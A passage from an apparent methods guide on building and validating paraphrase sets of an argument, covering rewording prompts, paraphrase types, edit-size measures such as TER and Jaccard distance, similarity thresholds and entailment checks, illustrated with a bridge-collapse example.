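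A model can draft this list from the categories in the table above (claims, quantities, hedges and so on), but a person should correct it, because an error in the list will spread to every version. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, had models condense persuasive texts into single factual sentences. Two annotators checked 200 of these and both accepted about 91%. The team considered most of the errors minor, such as turning "Introduce the law!" into "The law will be introduced," but in an argument that error would replace a demand with a prediction.

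The corrected list then goes into the instructions. For the bridge argument, a full prompt could look like this:

> Reword the argument below. Readers will use it to decide why a bridge collapsed, so each version must give them the same reasons, stated with the same confidence. Argument: "The bridge probably failed because two bolts were missing. Inspectors found both holes empty the day before, so the storm alone does not explain the collapse." Every version must keep these points: (1) the bridge failed and collapsed, which is one event and is certain; (2) two missing bolts are the probable cause, and "probably" applies to the cause; (3) inspectors found both holes empty one day before the collapse; (4) the inspectors' finding is the reason for the claim about the storm; (5) the storm may have contributed, but does not explain the collapse by itself. Do not add facts, reasons, examples or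 opinions. Do not drop, strengthen or weaken a hedge. Do not suggest that anyone was at fault. Keep the tone plain, and use between 21 and 31 words. You may change the vocabulary, the grammar, the emphasis, and the order of clauses and sentences. Write ten versions that differ from each other and from the original. Number them and add no comments. If you cannot write ten that follow these rules, write fewer.

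The word limits allow rewordings up to a fifth longer or shorter than the 26-word source. An experimenter studying tone would remove the instruction to keep it plain. Without the last sentence, a model that runs out of faithful rewordings may supply unfaithful ones to reach ten.

The numbered list is a rewording of the argument, so the model may copy its phrases and, for example, use "the probable cause" in half the versions. Rerunning the prompt with a differently worded list would show whether this is happening.

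Ten versions are rarely enough, since many will fail the checks. If the model writes all ten in one reply, it can avoid repeating itself because the earlier versions are in its context. Separate requests need some other source of variety, because a model that always picks its most likely next word will return the same text each time. Faghih and colleagues added a random tip to each request, such as reordering the clauses. Some of their tips would be risky for an argument. One is to add harmless connective words, but a word like "so" is rarely harmless there. They also requested some versions in a particular tone, and a "confident" version of the bridge argument could easily lose its "probably".

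To remove near-duplicates, they divided the number of words a version shares with the original by the length of the shorter text, and kept the version only if the result was below 0.8. This filter would reject all four earlier versions of the bridge argument. R1 scores 0.92, and R3 and R4 score 1, which seems right for near-copies. But R2 scores 0.88 even though it restructures both sentences, because it reuses 23 of the source's 26 words and the filter ignores their order, so it favours new vocabulary over new structure. The experimenter should also compare the versions with each other, since ten texts can all differ from the source and still be almost identical to one another.

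Other models check the remaining versions for entailment in both directions, and then human raters check them. Ideally the checking model differs from the one that wrote the versions, because a model that drops a hedge while writing may also fail to detect the loss while checking. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs, alongside a separate entailment model. When they also required a second language model to agree, the average number of versions per mathematics problem fell from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini, so the choice of checker can nearly halve the size of a set. Experimenters should keep the rejected versions so that others can see which kinds of rewording the checks removed.

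### Free paraphrase, named operations and explicit bans

The bridge prompt specifies what must not change and leaves the changes to the model. Many researchers give much looser instructions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each of about 53,000 test questions five times, preserving the meaning and avoiding negations. The model refused only 31 of the questions, usually because of explicit language. A free paraphrase prompt like this takes little effort and works on almost any text. It fixes the number of versions and little else, leaving the model to determine which words to replace, how far to depart from the source, and whether a hedge is part of the meaning.

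When the prompt doesn't specify what kind of change to make, models seem to make the same few changes repeatedly. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters to sort such paraphrases by type. More formal wording and synonyms were the most common changes, while switches between active and passive voice were much less common. The filters often misclassified texts, so the proportions are rough.

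The alternative is to name one operation at a time. Here are four that an experimenter might apply to the bridge argument:

| Operation | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "The bridge probably gave way because two bolts were missing" | "Snapped" would add a claim about how the bridge failed |
| Voice | "Both holes were found empty by inspectors the day before" | Without "by inspectors", the attribution disappears |
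| Clause order | "Because two bolts were missing, the bridge probably failed" | "Probably" now seems to apply to the failure instead of its cause |
| Nominalisation (turning a verb or adjective into a noun) | "The absence of two bolts probably caused the bridge's failure" | "The removal of two bolts" would imply that somebody took them out |

Naming an operation controls the kind of change but lets the model decide where to make it. The experimenter can then connect a shift in verdicts to one kind of rewording, which is difficult with a mixed set because effects can cancel out. When Chataigner and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on a set of questions about social stereotypes, more formal wording raised its accuracy by 1.9% relative to the original questions, and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. The average change across all five types of rewording was −0.1%. However, single operations tend to produce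 small edits, and some of the resulting sentences sound unnatural. The clause-order example also shows that a grammatically correct edit can still change the argument.

A prompt can forbid the model to add facts, drop hedges or change the argument's length. These bans are meant to protect the content, and they leave the model to choose how to reword it. An experimenter can also name a specific rewording operation in the same prompt. For a study of human judges, it probably makes sense to include the bans every time and to name operations only when the study is testing which kinds of change affect verdicts. The model may not follow the instructions in either case.

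### Which operations models carry out correctly

Linguists and computer scientists have divided paraphrasing into paraphrase types, each a single kind of change, and tested whether models can make each change on request. In *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on ten types. They used five prompting methods to produce 500 paraphrases, and 15 students judged whether the model had made the requested change.

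The model succeeded in 82% of attempts to change the word order, 82% of attempts to express the same content in quite different terms, and 78% of synonym substitutions. It did worse when a change forced other parts of the sentence to change too. It succeeded in 46% of attempts to change a word's part of speech, the type of change closest to nominalisation, and 38% of attempts to add, move or remove a subordinate clause. Each figure comes from 50 paraphrases, each judged by one annotator, so small differences mean little.

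When GPT-3.5 failed, it usually made a different change from the one requested (60% of failures) or returned the sentence unaltered (21%). Only 17% of the failures changed the meaning. Asking the model to reason step by step gave the highest success rate, 69%, compared with 63% when the prompt contained five examples. But annotators tended to prefer the wording produced with five examples, which may matter more if people will judge the texts.

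Success in these tests doesn't make a paraphrase suitable for an argument, because some paraphrase types add or remove information by definition. When asked for an "addition/deletion", GPT-3.5 inserted "on June 10" into a sentence that contained no date. The annotators' guidelines illustrate another type by changing "About 120 potential jurors" to "The jurors". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025), a thesis that brings together several of these studies, gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick". The two sentences are interchangeable in many conversations, but somebody who dislikes chihuahuas may be fond of other dogs. Types that add, delete or generalise are therefore unsuitable for rewording arguments, however well a model performs them.

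Luebbers (2025), in *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation*, later found that training helps small models a great deal. The study tested each version of Llama-3.1-8B on 260 sentences and counted an output as a success only if it made the requested change and no other. The original model succeeded 8% of the time. Fine-tuning on labelled examples raised this to 54%, and further training on human rankings raised it to 57%, although a three-point gap could easily be chance with samples of this size. Word order was among the types that remained difficult, even though GPT-3.5 had handled it well, so there may be no fixed list of hard operations.

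Chataigner and colleagues generated paraphrases with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, without fine-tuning them, and had people annotate 4,452 of the paraphrases. A paraphrase counted as valid if it followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural.

| Requested change | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| More formal style | 92% | 89% |
| Different prepositions | 82% | 65% |
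| Synonyms | 77% | 62% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33% | 39% |

Most of the failed voice changes broke the instruction to alter nothing else. The models swapped in synonyms, dropped content, or rearranged the sentence without changing its voice. Synonyms caused fewer failures but more damage than one might expect. DeepSeek reworded a passage about a family with young kids who needed a new roommate, in which two interested friends became two "fascinated" ones and the roommate became a "novel lodger". Since the annotators gave one reason for each failure, it is possible to work out how often meaning was the problem. It was the reason for rejecting roughly one in ten of GPT-4o's synonym versions and one in five of DeepSeek's. (Two annotators often disagreed about the synonyms, so these rates are soft.)

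Asking for more candidates only partly solves the problem. DeepSeek wrote five voice changes for each passage. If its successes had been spread randomly across passages, about 91% of passages would have had at least one valid version, but only 76% did. Some sentences seem hard to reword this way, and further attempts at them mostly fail.

All of these models are now well behind the best available, so their success rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The kinds of error they made are probably more useful, especially the tendency to make a few changes beyond the one requested.

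### Political statements reworded one construction at a time

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) tested whether grammar alone could change a model's political stance, using rewording instructions that combined named operations with bans. They began with 239 policy statements from voting advice websites, such as "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry." An existing dataset supplied two versions of each statement that reversed its meaning, one with "not" and the other with an opposite ("should be unable to").

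The team used Qwen3-8B to add as many as four meaning-preserving versions of each argument. One changed the grammatical voice. Another used an it-cleft, which emphasizes part of the sentence by moving it after "it is" ("It is the vaccination certificate that..."). A third used a wh-cleft, which adds emphasis with a question word ("What the organizers of events should be able to request is..."). The fourth used a support verb, replacing "request" with "make a request for".

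In each prompt, Huang and colleagues told the model to keep names, numbers, negation, modal verbs and the scope of quantifiers, and to mark a statement as "not applicable" if the operation didn't fit. After a manual check, 194 statements had a usable voice change and only 122 had a support-verb version. Meier and colleagues had wondered whether letting a model decline would reduce errors. That question remains open because Huang and colleagues didn't compare prompts with and without this option.

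Small changes got through despite strict prompts and a manual check. The it-cleft prompt forbids changing "a" to "the", but the published example changes "a vaccination certificate" to "the vaccination certificate". An it-cleft can also suggest that organizers should be able to request only the certificate, which the original statement doesn't imply.

Four models then rated their agreement with each version of each statement 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's average rating of the original statement and its average rating of the reworded one, calculated from the published variances.

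| Model | Support verb | Voice | Wh-cleft | It-cleft | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.74 | 2.06 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

Random variation between repeated answers was too small to explain these shifts. The support verb had the least effect in every model, and the it-cleft had the most among the meaning-preserving edits. This fits the idea that emphasis matters.

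The last two columns are harder to interpret, because a model that agrees with a statement should change its rating when the statement is reversed. The published formula compares the two ratings and doesn't show whether the researchers first inverted the scale for reversed statements.

Flip rates avoid this difficulty. They measure how often a model changed sides after a meaning-preserving edit or failed to change sides after a reversing one. Across the six edits, the highest rate was 27% for the smaller Gemma model and 19% for the larger one, and 23% for the smaller Qwen model and 14% for the larger one. Rates were higher for reversing edits than for preserving ones, so the models often missed a real change of meaning. The larger models look more reliable, but the rates exclude any pair in which the model took no clear side on one of the statements, and the larger Gemma took a clear side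 only slightly more than half the time.

The ratings came from small models reading single sentences, so they don't predict how people would respond to an argument. They still give experimenters a reason to record which operation produced each version, because judges could look much more consistent on a set of support-verb changes than on a set of clefts.

### Asking for the same level of persuasion

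Preserving the content may not preserve the force of an argument, and an obvious response is to tell the model to keep both. Modzelewski and colleagues did this while building Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages. Four models rewrote passages from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and online debates. In different conditions they paraphrased the passage, made its persuasion subtler, or made it stronger. (In a fourth condition they wrote new text from a one-sentence summary.)

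The paraphrasing prompt instructed the model to preserve the text's meaning and persuasion techniques, and not to make it "less or more persuasive". It defined persuasive text as language used in a specific way to influence readers, and listed six broad approaches, such as attacking someone's reputation and oversimplifying. It ended by repeating the instruction to keep the same level of persuasion.

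The team didn't measure whether the models complied. Two annotators read 400 of the English texts and judged whether each matched the facts of its source, contained any persuasion, and followed its instructions. Both annotators approved 88% of the texts on all three counts, and 98% on the two that concerned persuasion. But the persuasion question was yes-or-no, so a paraphrase far more persuasive than its source would pass. Nobody rated the strength of a paraphrase against the original or tested whether readers found the two equally convincing.

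Language models scored less than 1% lower on average at detecting persuasion in the English paraphrases than in the human-written originals. The score fell by about 20% when the rewriting model was instructed to make the persuasion subtler. This suggests that paraphrasing left the persuasion about as noticeable as before. It is only indirect evidence that the persuasion was equally effective, since people may be more easily moved by a technique they don't notice.

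The bridge prompt therefore specifies "the same reasons, stated with the same confidence". A checker can compare reasons and hedges line by line. A request for equal persuasiveness would instead require the model to predict how readers will react. Neither instruction ensures equally strong versions, and there is separate evidence that rewriting can change a text's stance.

### House style, and who should write the versions

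Modzelewski and colleagues also measured 196 linguistic features in 1,500 human-written persuasive texts and their machine-written counterparts. Even when simply paraphrasing, all four models used a more varied vocabulary than the human writers. On one measure of variety, GPT-4.1 Mini's paraphrases exceeded their sources by an average of 0.92 times the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 82% of the paraphrases had a more varied vocabulary than their source. Llama 3.3 in particular wrote longer sentences, used more commas, and varied its structure less from one sentence to the next.

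Meier and colleagues suggest that models may fall back on the kinds of paraphrase they saw most often in training. A single model will tend to write every version in a set in the same style. If a person wrote the source and Llama wrote all the versions, each comparison with the source also compares human prose with Llama's. Judges who dislike long sentences would then appear to be sensitive to rewording in general. Comparing the versions with each other reduces this problem, but tests only the range of wording that Llama produces.

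An experimenter who collects three versions from each of four models, instead of twelve from one, can check whether the shift in verdicts depends on which model did the writing. Using several models won't remove habits they share, such as their varied vocabulary. Human writers can supply some of the missing variety, since the human texts in Persuaficial repeated words more often and contained more inverted sentences than the model-written ones.

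People are slower and more expensive than language models, and they aren't necessarily more careful. Bhagat and Hovy's annotators accepted most changes of modality as paraphrases, and writers with the same standards would drop hedges too, so versions written by people need the same checks as any others. How many to include depends on the study's purpose. A set written entirely by models may represent an AI debate well, since the judges would read text written by models. A claim about how people respond to wording in general needs at least some versions written by people.

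## Measuring and grading the size of an edit

Edit magnitude is how far a version of an argument departs from its source in words, structure or embedding. A version may be almost a copy of its source or share hardly a phrase with it, and the prompt that produced it doesn't reliably show how large the edit is. Edit magnitude has to be measured, because a finding that judges were stable under rewording means little unless readers know how much rewording the judges saw. There are several ways to calculate it, and they give very different results for the bridge argument.

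### Counting edited words

The simplest measure is word-level edit distance, the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the source *s* into the version *v*. Dividing by the number of words in the source, written |*s*|, makes texts of different lengths comparable:

$$d_{\text{word}}(s,v)=\frac{\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}+\text{substitutions}}{|s|}.$$

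The source has 26 words. R1 keeps the claim but replaces "failed" with "collapsed" and "collapse" with "failure", so it scores 2/26, or 8%. R3 only drops "probably", which changes the claim, but it scores 1/26, or 4%.

R2 reuses 23 of the source's 26 words but scores 24/26, or 92%, which is close to what an unrelated text of the same length would get. The score is high because these three operations can only keep words that occur in the same order in both texts. The best alignment keeps 13 words, mostly in short runs such as "inspectors found both" and "so the storm". The measure counts moving "the day before" from the middle of the argument to the front as deleting the phrase in one place and writing it again in another.

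Translation edit rate (TER) deals with this by adding a fourth operation, moving a block of consecutive words. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, designed it to estimate how much work it would take to correct a machine translation. A move costs one edit however long the block is and however far it travels. With the source as the reference text, the formula is

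$$\text{TER}(s,v)=\frac{\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}+\text{substitutions}+\text{block moves}}{|s|}.$$

Fourteen edits are enough to turn the source into R2, so its rate is at most 54%. Six are moves:

- the first sentence goes to the end
- "the day before" goes to the front
- "the collapse" follows it
- within the sentence about the bolts, "two bolts were missing" moves to the start
- "missing" moves to just after "two"
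- "the bridge" moves to just after "probably"

The other eight edits insert "bolt", "it", "by", "itself" and "why", delete "alone" and "because", and change "were" to "are". Finding the minimum number of edits is too slow for long texts, so the standard method searches greedily and allows a move only if it puts the words exactly where the reference has them. Software may therefore report a somewhat higher figure than 54%.

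TER ignores meaning, as Snover and colleagues point out. In their example, a translation scores 31% although it means the same as the reference apart from a missing "American". For arguments, a low score for an edit that changes the meaning is a worse error. Moving one word in the source gives "The bridge failed because two bolts were probably missing", which scores 4%, but "probably" now applies to whether the bolts were missing rather than whether they caused the failure.

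### Phrases, grammar and embeddings

Another approach compares short phrases. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and *G<sub>n</sub>*(*s*) is the set of all those in the source. The distance is the share of the two texts' *n*-grams that occur in only one of them:

$$d_n(s,v)=1-\frac{|G_n(s)\cap G_n(v)|}{|G_n(s)\cup G_n(v)|}.$$

With *n* = 1, this measure compares only vocabulary and is called the Jaccard distance. R2 scores 31% because most of its words are in the source. But "the storm caused the collapse" and "the collapse caused the storm" have a distance of zero. With *n* = 2, the measure reflects some of the word order, and R2 rises to 74%.

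| Version | Change | Word edit distance | TER | Word pairs not shared | Same argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Two words replaced | 8% | 8% | 21% | Yes |
| R2 | Both sentences restructured | 92% | At most 54% | 74% | Yes, if order and emphasis may vary |
| R3 | "Probably" dropped | 4% | 4% | 12% | No |
| R4 | "Had already" added | 8% | 8% | 14% | Yes, in a debate about the cause |

(These figures ignore capital letters and punctuation.)

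Distance between parse trees measures grammar separately from vocabulary. A parser turns each text into a tree of grammatical relations, and the distance is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or relabelled to turn one tree into the other, divided by the number of nodes in the source's tree:

$$d_{\text{tree}}(s,v)=\frac{\text{node edits from }T_s\text{ to }T_v}{|T_s|}.$$

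If the labels record only grammatical roles, R1 scores zero because it replaces one verb with another and one noun with another. A version in which two *screws* were missing would also score zero. The measure is useful for showing whether a set contains any real restructuring, as long as the parser makes no mistakes, since the measure counts those as edits too.

Finally, a language model can convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content tend to point in similar directions. The usual measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings *e<sub>s</sub>* and *e<sub>v</sub>*:

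$$d_{\text{emb}}(s,v)=1-\frac{e_s\cdot e_v}{\lVert e_s\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}.$$

Embedding similarity suits paraphrases in principle, because "bought" and "acquired" should get similar embeddings despite their different spellings. But the results depend on the embedding model and are often insensitive to small words that matter. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) treats hedging as part of the same weakness and describes extra training that makes embeddings more sensitive to negation.

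### Edit size and meaning are separate scales

People often use embedding similarity to check whether a paraphrase preserves meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that accepts a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original exceeds a fixed cut-off. One such check, already in use, accepted all 56 rewrites that had changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The altered instructions scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups. The scores were least informative when a rewrite weakened an obligation ("must" to "should") or altered a quantity, and these changes are also among the easiest ways to damage an argument.

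Frias traces the problem to how people write. Reversing a statement usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully in new words changes nearly all of them. In his texts, vocabulary overlap with the original was about 0.72 for a typical reversal and about 0.06 for a full restatement. In 13 of 18 tests comparing the two groups, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every full restatement.

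He then wrote a faithful and an unfaithful version of each original in similar words, and another pair in different words. With word overlap held constant, some embedding models did much better. The best two ranked a faithful paraphrase above a reversal between 79% and 90% of the time, though these figures are rough because the set had only 80 pairs and one annotator. The design is still worth copying. For each argument, an experimenter can include a few deliberately unfaithful versions among the small edits and a few among the large ones, and see whether the checks catch both.

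R2 and R3 show the same pattern on a smaller scale. A usable paraphrase set should cover a wide range of edit sizes with almost no change in meaning, and measuring the size of an edit can't replace checking whether it preserves meaning.

### What a similarity threshold certifies

High similarity scores can also hide a change in style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts, most of them to track how online writing changed after the release of ChatGPT. In a controlled experiment, they also used a dozen plain prompts, such as "Rephrase the following text", to have GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all written by people before ChatGPT.

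Embedding similarity scores were high, with 87% above 0.95. Four team members also rated 20 pairs on a three-point scale, where 3 meant only minor differences in information. The average rating was 2.97.

Meanwhile the texts became more alike in style. Sourati and colleagues scored each text's complexity by averaging five features, including how often words repeat and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21 to 50% where the drop was statistically significant, although one pair of their published values gives a drop of 18%. In one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

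A score above 0.95 mainly shows that the two texts are about the same things and say broadly similar things about them. Texts can score this high despite a substantial change in style, and the score doesn't show that hedges were preserved. The human ratings don't show this either, since a rater could reasonably call a lost "probably" a minor difference in a long story. Before trusting the 0.95 threshold, an experimenter should measure, for comparison, the scores that the same embedding model gives to a contradiction of the argument and to an unrelated argument on the same topic.

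A low similarity threshold may still be useful for catching outputs in which the model answered the argument instead of rewording it, but it tends to reject the wrong texts when used to test equivalence. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) removed any polished text whose similarity to the original was below 0.85. That was a sensible way to keep polished texts close to their originals, but in a paraphrase set the same rule could discard the most heavily reworded faithful paraphrases and keep R3.

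### Producing edits of different sizes

One way to get edits of different sizes is to ask a model for them. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) had a model edit human-written peer reviews at four levels and then checked the results with embeddings.

| Requested edit | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.984 |
| Moderate | 0.926 |
| Extensive | 0.862 |
| Maximum | 0.680 |

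The levels came out in the right order, but the last step is about three times as large as each of the others. The sizes are averages, so a "moderate" edit of one review could easily be smaller than a "minimum" edit of another. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models changed the meaning significantly even when asked only to correct grammar.

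Word-based measures are probably better than embeddings for grading the size of an edit. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* (2023) compared research abstracts with versions that ChatGPT had polished. Embedding similarity barely distinguished the polished texts from the originals, while Jaccard distance and edit distance varied enough among the polished texts to measure how much ChatGPT had contributed.

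A 2026 study of persuasion contains a ready-made series of prompts that increase in strength. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, tried to predict which of two forum replies had changed someone's mind. A model scored each reply's use of six persuasion strategies from 1 to 10, and the reply with the higher average won. If the averages tied, or the model failed to answer in the right format, the system rephrased the replies and tried again:

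- Attempts 1 to 5 asked for the same content in different words.
- Attempts 6 to 10 asked for a strongly modified style.
- Attempts 11 to 15 asked for a neutral and respectful message, with any harmful, illegal or discriminatory content removed.
- Later attempts asked for a new message with the same content, written neutrally and without sexual, harmful, illegal or discriminatory material.

The first two steps could serve as a rough grading of edit size, although the second changes the tone. The last two are instructions to alter the content, so they are unsuitable for a paraphrase set. Labelling the four steps "small" to "very large" would mix changes of wording with changes of argument.

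The scoring models ran without randomness, so an unchanged text would always get the same score, and ties could break only if rewording changed a reply's persuasiveness score. Labruna and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts and never needed that many.

An experimenter can specify the kind or number of operations instead of a degree of change. In the prompts in *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), word-level changes are one level and changes to sentence structure are the next. The word-level examples include misspellings, which would be a bad idea with human judges, who might take them as a sign of carelessness.

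A fixed number of operations is easy to describe but can produce edits of different sizes. R1 has two synonym substitutions and scores 8%. A single change of voice, from "Inspectors found both holes empty" to "Both holes were found empty by inspectors", takes six word edits and scores 23%. Models also tend to make unrequested changes, as the annotation studies found, so a request for two operations may produce four.

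### Rewriting a text repeatedly

Feeding each paraphrase back to the model is also an unreliable way to make larger edits, because ten rounds may take a text no further from its source than two. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. The models mostly alternated between two groups of similar texts instead of moving steadily away from the source. They measured the edit distance between every pair of rounds. To score repetition, they averaged the distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, then subtracted that average from 1, so a score of 1 means that the texts repeat exactly every two rounds. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama-3-70B had one of the weakest cycles at 0.60.

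Neither switching randomly between four prompts nor alternating between four models broke the cycle. A more elaborate prompt with instructions to vary the grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67, but the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart was still only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. The team concluded that models mainly swap synonyms after the first round.

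Other chains keep drifting. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) includes some texts that settle into short cycles and others that continue to change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), researchers told models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly while preserving their full meaning. The texts steadily became less like the originals in both wording and content, and this happened fastest when three models took turns. These results conflict less than they seem to, because comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier can reveal a cycle but doesn't show how far both have moved from the source, and slow drift can add up over a hundred rounds.

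Repeated paraphrasing can also change how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, then paraphrase their own output, for five rounds in all. Half the sentences were chosen because they contained a marker of uncertainty or evidence, such as "suggests". Another model compared each result with the original and judged which sounded more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. The share that became less certain hardly changed, so accumulating noise alone doesn't explain the increase.

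For scientific findings, by contrast, most of the change in certainty occurred in the first round. The judging model seems a reasonable substitute for human annotators. Its judgments on 240 pairs correlated better with the annotators' consensus (0.47) than the average annotator's did (0.34), although the annotators agreed only weakly with one another.

Repeated rewriting is therefore a bad way to grade edits. Later rounds may increase the size of the edit little or not at all while still adding strength drift, and an error in an early round will probably persist in later ones. It is safer to generate every version directly from the source and to chain rewrites only when studying the effects of chaining.

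### Sorting versions by measured size

Each rewording should be graded by its measured edit size, not by the size the prompt requested. For the bridge argument, an experimenter might request ten light, ten moderate and ten heavy rewordings, calculate TER for each, and sort them into bins of below 15%, 15 to 40%, and above 40%. A "heavy" rewording that scores 12% goes into the lowest bin. R1 and R4 would also go there, and R2 would go into the highest if its measured rate is close to 54%. The experimenter should fix the bin limits before anyone sees the verdicts. The exact scores are also worth keeping, since a later analysis may fit verdict shift against edit size.

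Recording a second measure, such as tree distance, helps because two versions can both score 30% when one has ten new synonyms and the other has the same words in a different arrangement. The score also depends on the argument's length. Ten edited words are 38% of the bridge argument but only 4% of a 260-word speech, where they might all fall in the sentence that decides the debate. For longer arguments, scoring each sentence will show where the changes are concentrated.

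The bins will fill unevenly. Suppose the checks accept nine in ten small edits but only three in ten large ones. To get about twelve of each, the experimenter must generate about 13 small edits and 40 large ones. The large edits that pass may be unusual, for example mostly reorderings with few new words, so the published results should include each bin's acceptance rate.

Larger edits also tend to change other properties of a text, such as how long, readable, or clumsy it is. Suppose verdicts shift by three points in the small-edit bin and by eight in the large-edit bin, but the paraphrases average 26 words in the first bin and 31 in the second. The larger shift may reflect the judges' preference for length, which the experimenter would mistake for sensitivity to wording.

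Matching can help separate the effects of length and edit size. The experimenter could keep only versions of 25 to 27 words in every bin and compare the shifts again. If the five-point gap disappears, length was probably responsible. The experimenter could also compare longer and shorter versions *within* a bin, which shows the effect of length when edit size is about the same. Belem and colleagues used a similar matched-length analysis to test whether sentences sounded more certain because the models had shortened them, and found that length didn't fully explain the effect.

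Readability formulas allow the same kind of matching. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59.$$

The bridge source has a reading level of 6.3 and R2 has one of 5.9, so they are well matched despite the extensive rewording. (R2 has 29 words, so it would fail the length limit above.) The system in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) adjusts reading level automatically by replacing words, changing sentence structure or both. It then recalculates the reading level and keeps an edit only if the text passes a content check and either reaches the target range or gets closer to it. An experimenter could use such a loop to bring large and small edits to the same reading level,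 although each extra pass could change the argument.

Fluency is harder to match because no formula measures it well. A few raters who haven't seen the source could score each version for how natural it sounds, and the experimenter could then balance the scores across bins.

Matching works only where the bins overlap, so it fails if every large edit is longer than every small one. A model's style poses the same problem, because the more of a text a model rewrites, the more of its style the text is likely to have. Human-written versions in each bin would help, since they can be large edits without the machine style. Existing drafts could show what size of edit is normal for people. *MixDetect* (2026), a study of how to locate AI edits word by word, compares AI editing with pairs of first and second drafts by human writers. Those pairs can be used to calibrate the sizes of the bins, but they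 aren't suitable as paraphrases because people revising a draft are usually trying to improve the argument.

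## Checking equivalence with entailment models and language-model raters

An experiment on wording may need hundreds of candidate paraphrases, and few teams have the resources to have people compare every one with its source. Most therefore begin with automatic checks. Some use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Others prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Both kinds of check can wrongly reject a faithful paraphrase, which wastes effort, but accepting one that changes the meaning does more damage.

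### How an NLI model scores a pair

An NLI model takes two texts in a fixed order, a premise *a* and a hypothesis *b*. It chooses between three labels: entailment if a reader who accepts the premise should accept the hypothesis, contradiction if that reader should reject it, and neutral otherwise. The model computes a raw score *z* for each label and converts the three scores into numbers that add up to 1. For entailment,

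$$P_E(a,b)=\frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}.$$

If the raw scores are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −2 for contradiction, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A check that uses the most probable label would accept this pair, but one that requires an entailment probability of at least 0.75 would reject it.

Entailment runs in one direction, so the model has to score each pair twice. With source *s*, version *v* and cut-off τ, the usual test for a paraphrase is

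$$\min\{P_E(s,v),\;P_E(v,s)\}>\tau.$$

The version adds nothing and overstates nothing if the source entails it, and it leaves nothing out if it entails the source. The table shows the expected outcomes for the four versions of the bridge argument, worked out from the definitions rather than measured with a model.

| Version | Source entails version? | Version entails source? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
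| R1 (two words replaced) | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| R2 (both sentences restructured) | Yes, if readers take the holes to be bolt holes | Yes | Accept |
| R3 ("probably" dropped) | No | Yes | Reject |
| R4 ("had already" added) | Yes | Yes | Accept |

Checking entailment in only one direction isn't enough. R3, for example, entails the source, so a check that only looked for lost content would accept it. R2 would fail a strict logical test, but a good NLI model should accept it because the people who labelled the training data judged what a reader would normally conclude.

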